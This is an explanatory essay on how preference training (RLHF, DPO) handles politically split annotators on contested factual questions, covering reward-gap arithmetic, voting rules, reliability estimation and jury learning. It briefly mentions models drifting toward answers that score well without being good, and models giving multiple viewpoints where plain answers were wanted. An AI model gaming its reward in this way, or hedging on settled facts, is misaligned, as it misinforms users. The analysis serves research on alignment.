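# Political neutrality of preference-trained language models on contested factual questions

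## Preference training, contested facts and the meanings of neutrality

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. In part of this adjustment, workers compare answers and record which is better, and developers change the model so that it produces more answers of the preferred kind. This method is difficult to apply when workers disagree along party lines, and it raises a particular problem when they disagree about what is true as well as what should be done.

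In July 2025 the White House issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which seeks to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". OpenAI and Anthropic have built tests of political bias. But *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that there is no widely accepted definition of neutrality. The order's two requirements can also conflict. If one party's supporters hold more false beliefs on a topic than the other's, a truth-seeking model will contradict them more often and will look biased to them.

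### How preference training works

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one such model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. The output from Tülu 3, a model with further training, named Bush, included the dates of his two terms and ended there.

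That further training usually begins with examples of questions and good answers, which teach the model the format. Preference training follows. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

1. Annotators, the people whose judgements train the model, rank possible answers to the same prompt. A record of which of two answers an annotator thinks better is a preference label.
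2. Where several annotators have judged the same answers, developers combine their judgements, for instance by majority vote.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the combined judgements. It gives any answer a single score.
4. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. The reward model only approximates what people want, and without a restraint the language model drifts towards answers that score well without being good.

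Several early projects let annotators rate how strongly they preferred an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but reduced these ratings to a choice between A and B for training, which discarded the strength of the preference. A label also does not show that the preferred answer is correct. Lambert notes that this answer only has to be better than the alternative, perhaps because it is clearer or less wrong, and that both may be false. So even when annotators know the facts, their labels reflect tone and clarity as well as truth.

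Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it measures how much the model's probability of producing each answer has changed since this training began, then trains the model to widen the gap in favour of the chosen answer. This is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute. Disagreements among annotators are still a problem, because the derivation of DPO assumes, like the usual reward model, that every answer has one underlying score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other. Lambert stresses that DPO also learns a reward model, but within the language model itself.

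Training on checkable outcomes uses a short program, rather than human preferences, to mark the model's answers. When asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the model earns a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. When asked for computer code, it earns the reward if the code passes a set of tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the method well known, and it now takes a growing share of the computing power that developers spend on training. Evidence could settle a dispute about facts, but no short program can work out, for example, whether human activity is warming the climate. Someone has to give the program the answer, and people who dispute the claim will dispute that answer too.

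### Three assumptions about the labels

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions that must hold for preference labels to be worth learning from: each annotator has a preference about the answers, the task captures this preference, and pooling recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

They themselves challenge both the assumption that stable preferences exist and the way preferences are measured. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random replies. When they left out the least consistent annotators in two sets of annotation data, the majority view of whether an item was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. This large effect means that some of the apparent disagreement is not real.

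In disputes about facts, a committed partisan may give the same answer every time, and the task may record it faithfully. Both of those assumptions then hold, but the assumption about pooling, which is the one at issue here, can still fail.

Whether pooling makes sense depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what their community believes. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a representative panel whose decision binds the designers whether or not it is correct.

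Coyne allows that a majority vote may be defensible for a plain matter of fact, on reasoning that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, then a majority is more reliable than any one voter and becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows. Party loyalty undermines this independence. If 60 of 100 annotators support one party and everyone answers a factual question along party lines, the majority label reflects what those 60 believe. Replacing 20 of them with supporters of the other party would reverse the label without any change in the facts.

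The same distinction applies to a common proposal for reform. Brookings recommends that developers recruit annotators from a wider range of political backgrounds. This is sensible if the aim is to learn what the public thinks, though on Coyne's account developers should then also keep the percentages instead of recording only the winning answer. It is less obviously a way to find out what is true, because a perfectly balanced pool that splits by party on a factual claim produces a tie. For facts, Coyne would select annotators for what they know, which raises the question of who judges their knowledge.

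### Questions of fact and questions of value

A contested factual question is one that evidence could settle in principle but that political groups answer differently. "Is the climate warming because of human activity?" is an example, and someone who gets it wrong has made a mistake. "Should carbon be taxed?" is a different kind of question, because two people could agree on every temperature record and every economic forecast and still disagree about the tax if one gives more weight to energy bills now and the other to damage later. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same pair to mark its scope, which includes support for carbon taxes but excludes whether climate change is occurring.

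Many political questions mix fact and value. "Do immigrants commit more crime?" has no single answer until somebody chooses a measure. One could count arrests, convictions or people in prison, and include or leave out offences against immigration law, which citizens can hardly commit. The comparison could be with all native-born residents or only with those of the same age and sex, and "immigrants" could mean everyone born abroad or only those without legal status. Each version has a factual answer, but which version matters is partly a question of value. A bare "true" or "false" hides that choice, and a model can favour one side by quoting a true figure for the version that suits that side.

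Because questions differ in this way, a single rule for neutral answers works badly. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts to build an automated judge of AI answers about the news. The experts settled on a flowchart that sorts the prompt before anyone looks at the answer. A "should" question calls for a balanced presentation, while a question with a false premise calls for a correction that does not go too far. Treating strongly and weakly supported claims as equals counts as a failure of neutrality.

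Two experts independently applied these rules to about 160 answers. Their agreement on whether each answer was neutral was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.67 that the team required. Their agreement on which way the non-neutral answers leaned was 0.65, slightly below that threshold. These figures concern framing. The team treats factual accuracy as a separate standard and has not yet reported results for it.

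### Four meanings of neutrality

People who call a model neutral, or biased, on contested facts may have any of four things in mind.

- **Error parity**: the model is wrong equally often about claims that favour each side.
- **Verdict parity**: the model rules against each side's claims equally often. A verdict here is a ruling that a claim is true, false or undecided.
- **Equal treatment**: the model handles mirror-image requests from each side in the same way. If it will write a persuasive essay for one party, it will write an equally good one for the other.
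- **Equal approval**: people on each side accept the model's answers at the same rate.

Democrats in the United States accept the claim that human activity is the main cause of recent warming more often than Republicans do. This example treats climate scientists' view that the claim is true as the ground truth, the label against which a tester marks the model. The table shows how two possible verdicts fare.

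| Meaning | The model rules "true" | The model rules "undecided" |
|---|---|---|
| Error parity | Correct, so it adds no error on either side | An error, on a claim that favours Democrats |
| Verdict parity | One ruling against the Republican position, which a ruling against a Democratic one must offset | No ruling against anyone |
| Equal treatment | Passes if the model would hold the opposite claim to the same standard of evidence | Passes only if the model is as cautious about equally well-supported claims that favour Republicans |
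| Equal approval | Probably pleases Democrats more | Could please both sides, or neither; only a survey can tell |

"True" is the right verdict under error parity, but "undecided" is safer under verdict parity. A single answer is not enough to judge equal treatment.

Error parity and verdict parity can conflict for purely arithmetical reasons. In a hypothetical test, 10 of the 50 claims that favour the left are false, as are 20 of the 50 that favour the right. (The sides could be swapped.) A model that judges every claim correctly has error parity, because it makes no mistakes on either side, but it rejects twice as many claims from the right. To reject equal numbers, it must make at least ten mistakes. For example, if it rejected five true claims from the left and accepted five false ones from the right, it would reject 15 claims and make five errors on each side. It would then satisfy both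 kinds of parity, but it would be less accurate, and all ten mistakes would help the right.

Error parity is therefore not very informative unless the tester also reports how many errors there are and whom they help. It also requires a ground truth, which is what the parties dispute. Verdict parity requires no ground truth, which is part of its appeal, but its result depends heavily on who picked the claims. Equal approval requires only people to rate the answers. Stray and colleagues base their definition of neutrality on it, seeking the answer with the highest approval shared by both sides, but they apply it only to value questions. On a factual question, the answer both sides like may be wrong.

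Political philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before language models existed. John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect and, according to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), argued that a state cannot achieve all three together. He thought neutrality of effect was clearly impossible, since institutions such as schools bias the social climate even when they aren't meant to.

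### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, extend this scepticism to language models. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no model can fully achieve it. The ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a view. Saying nothing is not neutral either, because silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even if a model were neutral, nobody could prove it, because nobody can fully trace the consequences of its answers or establish the intentions behind them.

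They also give technical reasons. Training data and annotators introduce their own biases, and because a model's answers vary between attempts, it could be neutral on average but slanted in a particular conversation.

They still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, which they say, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to do so. Four apply to a single answer. The model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, set out all the reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the bias. Three apply to a model's behaviour as a whole. The model can respond in the same way whoever is asking and whichever party the question is about, which is close to equal treatment; it can mirror each user's leanings; or its developer can publish an account of its biases. The eighth leaves individual models slanted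 and relies on the public having a variety of them to choose from.

Each approach has a drawback, as the proposal acknowledges. Refusing to answer frustrates people who need information. Presenting every viewpoint can make weak claims seem more credible than they are.

These problems are worse on contested facts. If a model mirrored its users, one person would read that human activity is warming the planet and another that it is not. Fisher and colleagues offer a decision tree that separates requests for information from requests for opinion and includes a branch for contested facts, but they concede that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is hard to place in it. The branch also depends on whether people dispute a fact and whether the user asks in good faith, not on how strong the evidence is. When they tested models current in early 2025, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 82.4%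 of good-faith questions about American political conspiracy theories, which they scored as the desired behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where they had wanted a plain answer. The percentages are rough, because GPT-4o classified the answers and human checkers agreed only 75% of the time on a small sample.

The argument that neutrality is impossible is strongest for disputes about values. If there is no neutral point between two views on abortion, a model cannot take a neutral position. A factual question can be answered without such a point. The correct answer may lie at one end of the political spectrum, and a model that gives it has not favoured that end in the sense that error parity forbids. Fisher and colleagues come close to saying this when they warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints,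 so that pursuing neutrality could introduce misinformation. However, their technical reasons for thinking neutrality impossible apply equally to factual questions. A model that learns from annotators who split by party will pick up their errors, and a developer who wants to correct those errors needs a source of ground truth that the side it contradicts may not trust.

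## What one reward score learns when annotators split by party

A reward model gives each answer one score, so a developer who trains it on labels from two parties has to combine two sets of beliefs into one number. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern (2026) argues that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model combines their preferences, much as an election does. Halpern contrasts this with the usual view, which treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting labels as noisy readings of a common ground truth.

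### From labels to a reward gap

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns the difference between two answers' scores, r₁ and r₂, into the chance that an annotator prefers the first:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With one pair of answers and many labels, the fit is exact. If a share p of the labels favours answer 1, the gap is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

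In an invented example, two groups of annotators who support different parties compare the answers "true" and "false" to a factual claim. Group A prefers "true" 90% of the time and group B 20% of the time. On a panel that is 60% group A, the share of labels for "true" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, and the reward gap in its favour is about 0.49. On a panel that is 40% group A, the share is 48% and the gap is about −0.08, so changing only the mix of annotators gives "false" the higher score.

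The switch happens when group A makes up about 43% of the panel, rather than 50%, because group A is more united than group B. A panel split equally between the parties gives 55% for "true". Balanced recruitment therefore does not guarantee a neutral score, and here it favours the party whose supporters are more united.

The score also doesn't show where the 62% came from, because a panel whose annotators each chose "true" 62% of the time would produce the same gap as the panel that splits by party. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain the pooled comparisons, and in the split panel no annotator in either group resembles that user.

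### From the reward gap to the trained model

When developers train the language model, they subtract from the reward the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point: a number, beta (β), multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the work that introduced DPO, give the exact solution:

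trained probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Here y is an answer, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula divides the reward by beta, a small beta magnifies the gap. If beta is 0.1, a gap of 0.49 becomes 4.9. If the model was equally likely to answer "true" or "false" before training, its odds of answering "true" after training are e^4.9, or roughly 134 to 1, so it gives that answer about 99% of the time.

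*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the two-answer case. After training, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times *s*^(1/β), where *s* is the share of annotators who prefer it. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. In the paper's example, an answer with 80% support ends up with a probability of 99.9999% when β is 0.1. The result holds for both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO.

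| Panel | Labels for "true" | Reward gap | Trained model answers "true", beta 0.1 | Trained model answers "true", beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% group A | 62% | 0.49 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 50% group A | 55% | 0.20 | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 40% group A | 48% | −0.08 | 31% | 0.03% |

These figures assume an even starting point, but a real model may have trained on a lot of text about the claim before any annotator saw it. If the model starts out 99% likely to answer "true", the panel that is 40% group A lowers this only to 98% at a beta of 0.1. At a beta of 0.01, the penalty is weak enough that the same panel's 52% majority against "true" lowers it to 3%.

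A strong penalty has the opposite drawback of preserving any slant in the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this happens even when the reward model represents annotators' preferences perfectly. They also consider training with no penalty. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer, the best-scoring model then gives that answer every time. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the minority's view disappears from the output.

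These results describe where training would end if it were perfect. Developers can stop early, as Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI does, which leaves the model closer to its starting point but does not change the target. Real reward models also apply what they learn from one prompt to others. The percentages in the table therefore show the direction and strength of the effect, but are not predictions for any particular model.

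Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. both treat this amplification as a fault and propose training methods that preserve the minority's share. Their case is good for questions of value but weaker for questions of fact. As Rafailov et al. mention in passing, a model should learn about a misconception that half the population believes, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers. A model that said "true" 62% of the time and "false" 38% of the time would represent the first panel faithfully, but it would misinform many users whichever answer is right.

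Slocum and colleagues concede that exaggerating the majority's preference can help when annotators differ through random error, since it removes noise much as a majority vote does. In the preference data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to noise. So this exaggeration is useful if the majority is usually right. But when a claim splits annotators by party, the majority depends on who happened to be recruited, and the reward score confidently favors that side.

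### Three answers and the Borda count

A model can also reply that a claim is disputed, and this third answer changes how the votes add up. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the general rule for combining votes in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". An annotator's party is hidden context because the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers.

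A reward model trained on labels from annotators who split by party provably ranks answers by their Borda count, provided that developers pick the pairs to compare at random and collect enough labels. An answer's Borda count is the average rate at which it beats the other answers. This matches an old voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns points according to its place. With two answers the rule is the same as a majority vote, but with three it can give a different winner.

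*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses five people's favourite colours to show how a reward model can score one answer highest when most people prefer another. The same can happen with a factual dispute. Suppose three annotators from group A rank "true" first, "disputed" second and "false" last, while two from group B rank "disputed" first, "false" second and "true" last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, "disputed" scores 7, "true" scores 6 and "false" scores 2. The reward model gives its highest score to "disputed", although three of the five annotators prefer "true" to it.

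If the developer drops "false" from the candidate answers, the only comparison left is between "true" and "disputed", which "true" wins by three to two. The verdict therefore depends on whether the candidates include "false", even though nobody ranked it first. Since a language model usually writes the candidates itself, this part of the outcome depends on which answers it happened to produce.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. The three annotators from group A can get the verdict they want by recording that they prefer "false" to "disputed", the reverse of their real preference. "True" then scores 6, "false" 5 and "disputed" 4. This takes coordination and some knowledge of the system, but committed partisans have a motive to do it, unlike people comparing recipes.

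In contrast to the Borda result, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reinforcement learning from human feedback respects pairwise majorities when a single annotator labels each comparison. Under that assumption, "true" would win in the example. The voting rule therefore depends on how the developer collects labels, and neither rule uses evidence about the claim.

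Some evidence suggests that hidden context matters in real reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on "jailbreak" prompts, written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. These annotators differed in their instructions, not their politics, but the combined data had the same defect as labels from a panel split by party, because one score had to cover two standards and nothing in the input showed which applied.

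A single reward score also cannot distinguish a false answer from one that is correct on another reading of the question. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia in its wider form was established. Training towards one date discards the other, though both are defensible.

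Their data are less persuasive than the example. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts, with three answers and three participants per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. But the participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers that a majority accepted. The 79% figure may reflect lenient judges as much as different historical or cultural viewpoints.

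### How far the result can fall from what annotators want

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American grants for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need the grants, but the chatbot learns from the pooled labels to leave it out.

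Pooled labels rank answers by their average value to annotators if, roughly, the hidden differences between people affect each answer independently and in the same way. A party split violates this condition because the people who rate "true" highly also rate "false" low. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

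Gölz and colleagues measure how large the loss can be with a ratio they call distortion. It is the best average satisfaction any model could provide divided by the average satisfaction the trained model provides, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that users might get only a quarter of what was possible. In their set-up, each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a personal Bradley-Terry model. A parameter k sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more (the paper calls it beta, but it is unrelated to the training penalty beta). When k is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

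If each person labels one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority places a tiny value on every answer except the special one. Gölz and colleagues set the sizes of the two groups so that every pair of answers ties at 50%. The special answer provides 2.5 times as much satisfaction as any other, but the labels look the same for all of them, so no method can pick it out. The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. It is steepest near zero and then flattens, so a faint preference influences the labels more than its strength deserves.

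Ordinary reward modelling does worse than this limit. For large k, its distortion without a penalty for moving away from the starting model is at least about k, twice the theoretical minimum, and may grow with the square of k. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially. In the example showing this, nearly all the comparisons involve one popular answer that the starting model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and the penalty restricts the trained model to those two.

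An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the theoretical minimum. It drops the single score and looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. But its guarantee applies to the average over everybody, and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that it does not extend to subgroups. They obtain a guarantee for each group by letting the model give different groups different answers.

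Distortion concerns how satisfied people are, so it is useful for judging equal approval but has no bearing on error parity. If members of both parties would be happiest to read a falsehood that flatters them, a model with no distortion would write it. The theory of voting can show that pooled labels represent annotators badly. A better voting rule would represent them better, but expecting it to make the model more accurate requires some reason to think that the annotators, taken together, tend towards the truth.

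### Condorcet's theorem and party blocs

The best-known reason to trust a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the first and simplest jury theorem. If 11 voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

If the same 11 people vote in party blocs of six and five, the larger bloc always wins. If each bloc is right on 70% of claims, the majority is also right on 70%, which is no better than a single voter. Adding another thousand people who vote with their parties would not make the majority more accurate.

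Real partisans do not vote as perfect blocs. In the running example, one in ten annotators in group A says "false", and one in five in group B says "true". If each annotator decides independently at those rates, a panel of 101 people, 61 of them from group A, will return a majority for "true" more than 99.9% of the time. This holds whether the claim is true or false, because the rates describe how these annotators respond to this claim. Enlarging the panel makes the majority more predictable without changing its accuracy.

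*More, better or different?* (2024) reviews several later versions of Condorcet's theorem that allow voters to differ in ability and use their average chance of being right in place of the individual one. In the panel that is 60% group A, the average annotator is right 62% of the time if the claim is true and 38% of the time if it is false, so a large panel will almost certainly be right in the first case and wrong in the second. Determining which case applies requires already knowing whether the claim is true.

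The same review recounts a version of the jury theorem that Ladha proved in 1992 for voters whose errors are not independent, so correlation does not always make a majority unreliable. If errors are only mildly correlated, perhaps because voters read some of the same newspapers, the group may still be right more often than its individual members. But *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) calls independence perhaps the hardest assumption to relax, and notes that correlated votes can substantially reduce the benefit of a large electorate.

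Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in tension, as party politics illustrates. Annotators look independent only once an analyst holds fixed every influence they share, including the claim itself and what party leaders have said about it. But then there is no general reason to think that each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong, because on some claims the shared influences mislead most of the people they reach.

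### Estimating which annotators are reliable

A majority vote counts every annotator equally. If some annotators are more accurate than others, it makes sense to give the more accurate ones more weight. Statisticians have a standard way to estimate accuracy without an answer key, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 to recover patients' true answers from inconsistent records. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) credits models of this kind with replacing the plain majority vote in work on crowdsourced labels.

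In its simplest form, for true-or-false questions, each annotator has a fixed but unknown chance of being right. The true answers are unknown as well. A common procedure estimates both in turn:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy by how often they match the current guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to accurate annotators.
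4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

This works well on ordinary tasks. If nine people label pictures of animals and one of them clicks at random, the random clicker agrees with the others only by chance and soon loses all influence. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a workhorse of the field and identifies its key assumption, that annotators' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. Under that assumption, agreement is evidence of accuracy because only the truth could make people agree, but party loyalty also makes them agree.

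A second difficulty is that the labels don't show which group is reliable, and more data of the same kind cannot fix this. Suppose annotators label many partisan claims, half of which favour each side. Group A says "true" to 90% of the claims that favour it and 20% of those that favour group B, and group B does the reverse. If the claims favouring group A are true and the others false, group A is right 85% of the time and group B 15%. If the claims favouring group B are true and the others false, these figures are reversed. Both explanations predict the same labels with the same probability.

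Statisticians break this symmetry by making assumptions. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists three common ones, and each has a clear political meaning when annotators split by party.

- The average annotator is right at least half the time. On a panel that is 60% group A, the average accuracy is 57% if group A is reliable and 43% if group B is. The assumption therefore selects the larger group, and the verdict again depends on recruitment.
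- Every annotator is right at least half the time. Neither explanation satisfies this, since each puts one group at 15%. The best remaining fit on the same panel accepts group A's answers and sets group B's accuracy at exactly 50%. The method treats the minority as people who click at random and gives their labels no weight.
- One named annotator is right at least half the time. This settles every disputed claim in favour of that annotator's party.

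Each of these is harmless when labellers disagree about pictures of animals, but using any of them on partisan claims amounts to deciding whom to believe before anyone has looked at the evidence.

### Items with known answers

The alternative, and the most promising defence of pooled labels, is to include some items whose answers are known. Most factual questions are not partisan, and supporters of both parties can give the boiling point of water or the capital of Peru. Developers could measure each annotator's accuracy on such items and weight that annotator's labels on disputed claims accordingly.

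The defence works only if annotators who are accurate on the anchors are also accurate on the partisan claims, and the split between the groups can test this. If both groups get 92% of the anchors right, a member of each, erring independently, would disagree on about 15% of true-or-false claims at that accuracy. In the running example, a member of group A and a member of group B disagree about the claim 74% of the time. If the claim is true, group B is only 20% accurate on it, and if it is false, group A is only 10% accurate. For at least one group, then, accuracy on neutral items is a poor predictor of accuracy on this claim, and the neutral items do not show which group that is.

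A developer who ignores this and assumes that every annotator is 92% accurate will get confident but meaningless results. If 60 of 100 annotators belong to group A, the calculation makes it nearly certain that the claim is true. If only 40 do, 48 annotators say "true" and 52 say "false", and the same calculation gives odds of about 17,000 to 1 that the claim is false.

If the groups did differ on the anchors, with group A 90% accurate and group B 80% accurate, the method would favor group A's answer with either panel. The result would no longer depend on recruitment, but a modest advantage in general knowledge would settle a dispute that may not stem from differences in general knowledge. Experiments can measure how much partisans' accuracy drops on claims that touch their party, but only for claims whose answers the experimenters already know.

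Partisan anchors would do much better. Suppose the anchors are settled claims that favour group A, some true and some false. Group A says "true" to 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, while group B says "true" to 20% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Both groups are heavily biased, yet both respond a little to the facts. Now 60 annotators from group A and 40 from group B judge a new claim of the same kind, and 54 members of group A and 8 members of group B call it true. If the claim were false, about 48 and 4 would have done so. Starting from even odds, the odds that the claim is true are now about 53 to 1. With 40 annotators from group A and 60 from group B, the same rates of agreement give odds of about 62 to 1, so both panels lead to the same verdict.

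Labels that split by party can contain information about the truth, but to extract it, a developer needs to know how each group responds to true and false claims of that kind. Response rates measured on settled claims may not apply to a new claim that is more heated. Group A might call 90% of heated claims true whether or not they are, and its support would then not be evidence that the new claim is true.

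Somebody must also choose the anchors, the questions with preset answers used to check annotators. Coyne observes that when developers write these "gold-standard" labels themselves, they are asking annotators to reproduce the developers' judgement rather than supply independent evidence. Nobody minds this for questions about boiling points, but on partisan questions, the side that the answer key contradicts will distrust it. The anchors that both parties would accept tend to be the least partisan, so they reveal the least about how partisanship affects an annotator's answers.

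## Training methods that keep annotators' disagreement

Majority votes, reliability weights and items with known answers are all ways of turning many labels into one. Several training methods instead teach a model how annotators disagree. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on offensive language, tone and style. The methods give different answers from one another on a factual claim that splits the parties, and none of them uses evidence about the claim.

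### The argument that disagreement is information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that a sentence can have more than one correct annotation. They propose having many people annotate the same sentence and keeping the range of reasonable readings, which they call "crowd truth". They base this on the much broader claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus.

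Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts a single ground truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", but not for questions such as "Is this comment toxic?". Two people can take the same joke differently without either making a mistake, and a majority vote throws away that difference. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold.

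On a factual question, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, annotators who contradict each other can't both be right. Plank separates variation from error and gives lapses of attention as an example of error. A partisan's sincere false belief is neither a lapse of attention nor a second correct answer. Plank lists distinguishing error from real variation as an open problem, and for partisan claims, doing so requires already knowing the truth. Aroyo and Welty's broader claim is even less suited to factual questions because, taken literally, it would make the cause of recent warming depend on whom a developer recruited.

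Researchers still debate whether to reduce annotators' labels to one. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 at seven computing venues, call the search for a single label a "consensus trap". Their criticism has some merit even for factual questions, because a split can reveal that a question is ambiguous, as "Do immigrants commit more crime?" is. Experts disagree too. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a misinformation data set in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web links. It makes sense to keep the labels separate so that developers can investigate such splits, but that doesn't mean a model's verdict should reflect them.

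### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues let the developer decide openly whose labels count. Their method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new item, using the text, the annotator's past labels and characteristics such as age or politics.
2. The developer sets the make-up of a jury. One of their own examples has six conservatives and six liberals.
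3. The program fills the seats at random with annotators who fit, predicts their labels and takes a majority vote. It repeats this with many juries.
4. The program returns the verdict of the median jury and shows how often other juries differed.

In the running example, 90% of group A and 20% of group B prefer "true". A jury with six seats for each group would cast an average of 6.6 of its 12 votes for "true", or 55%. About 52% of such juries would return a majority for "true", 30% would tie and 17% would return "false". The median jury has seven votes for "true", so the verdict is "true".

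Jury learning also includes a search for the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse its average decision. In this example, moving one seat from group A to group B is enough, because the average falls to 5.9 votes, or 49%. The search is probably the method's most useful feature for factual disputes, because a developer can use it to see when the verdict depends on who is on the jury, though not to tell which jury is right.

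Gordon and colleagues tested the method only on toxicity, using 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. When they removed annotators' identities and kept only their group memberships, the error rose to 0.81. Most of the improvement came from knowing the individual annotator rather than their groups. Annotators' party might matter more for partisan claims, but this experiment did not include any.

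They also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries analysed changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual. The moderators' juries had far higher proportions of non-White and non-binary people than the original data, but roughly the same proportions of liberals and conservatives.

Gordon and colleagues claim that the procedure is fair, but not that its outcomes are. They warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and misinformed jurors would likewise produce an inaccurate one. The method lets developers give more jury seats to people with relevant training, such as doctors with a particular background. This makes more sense for a factual question than balancing the jury by party, but it brings back the problem of who chooses the experts.

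### Rewards with a spread of scores

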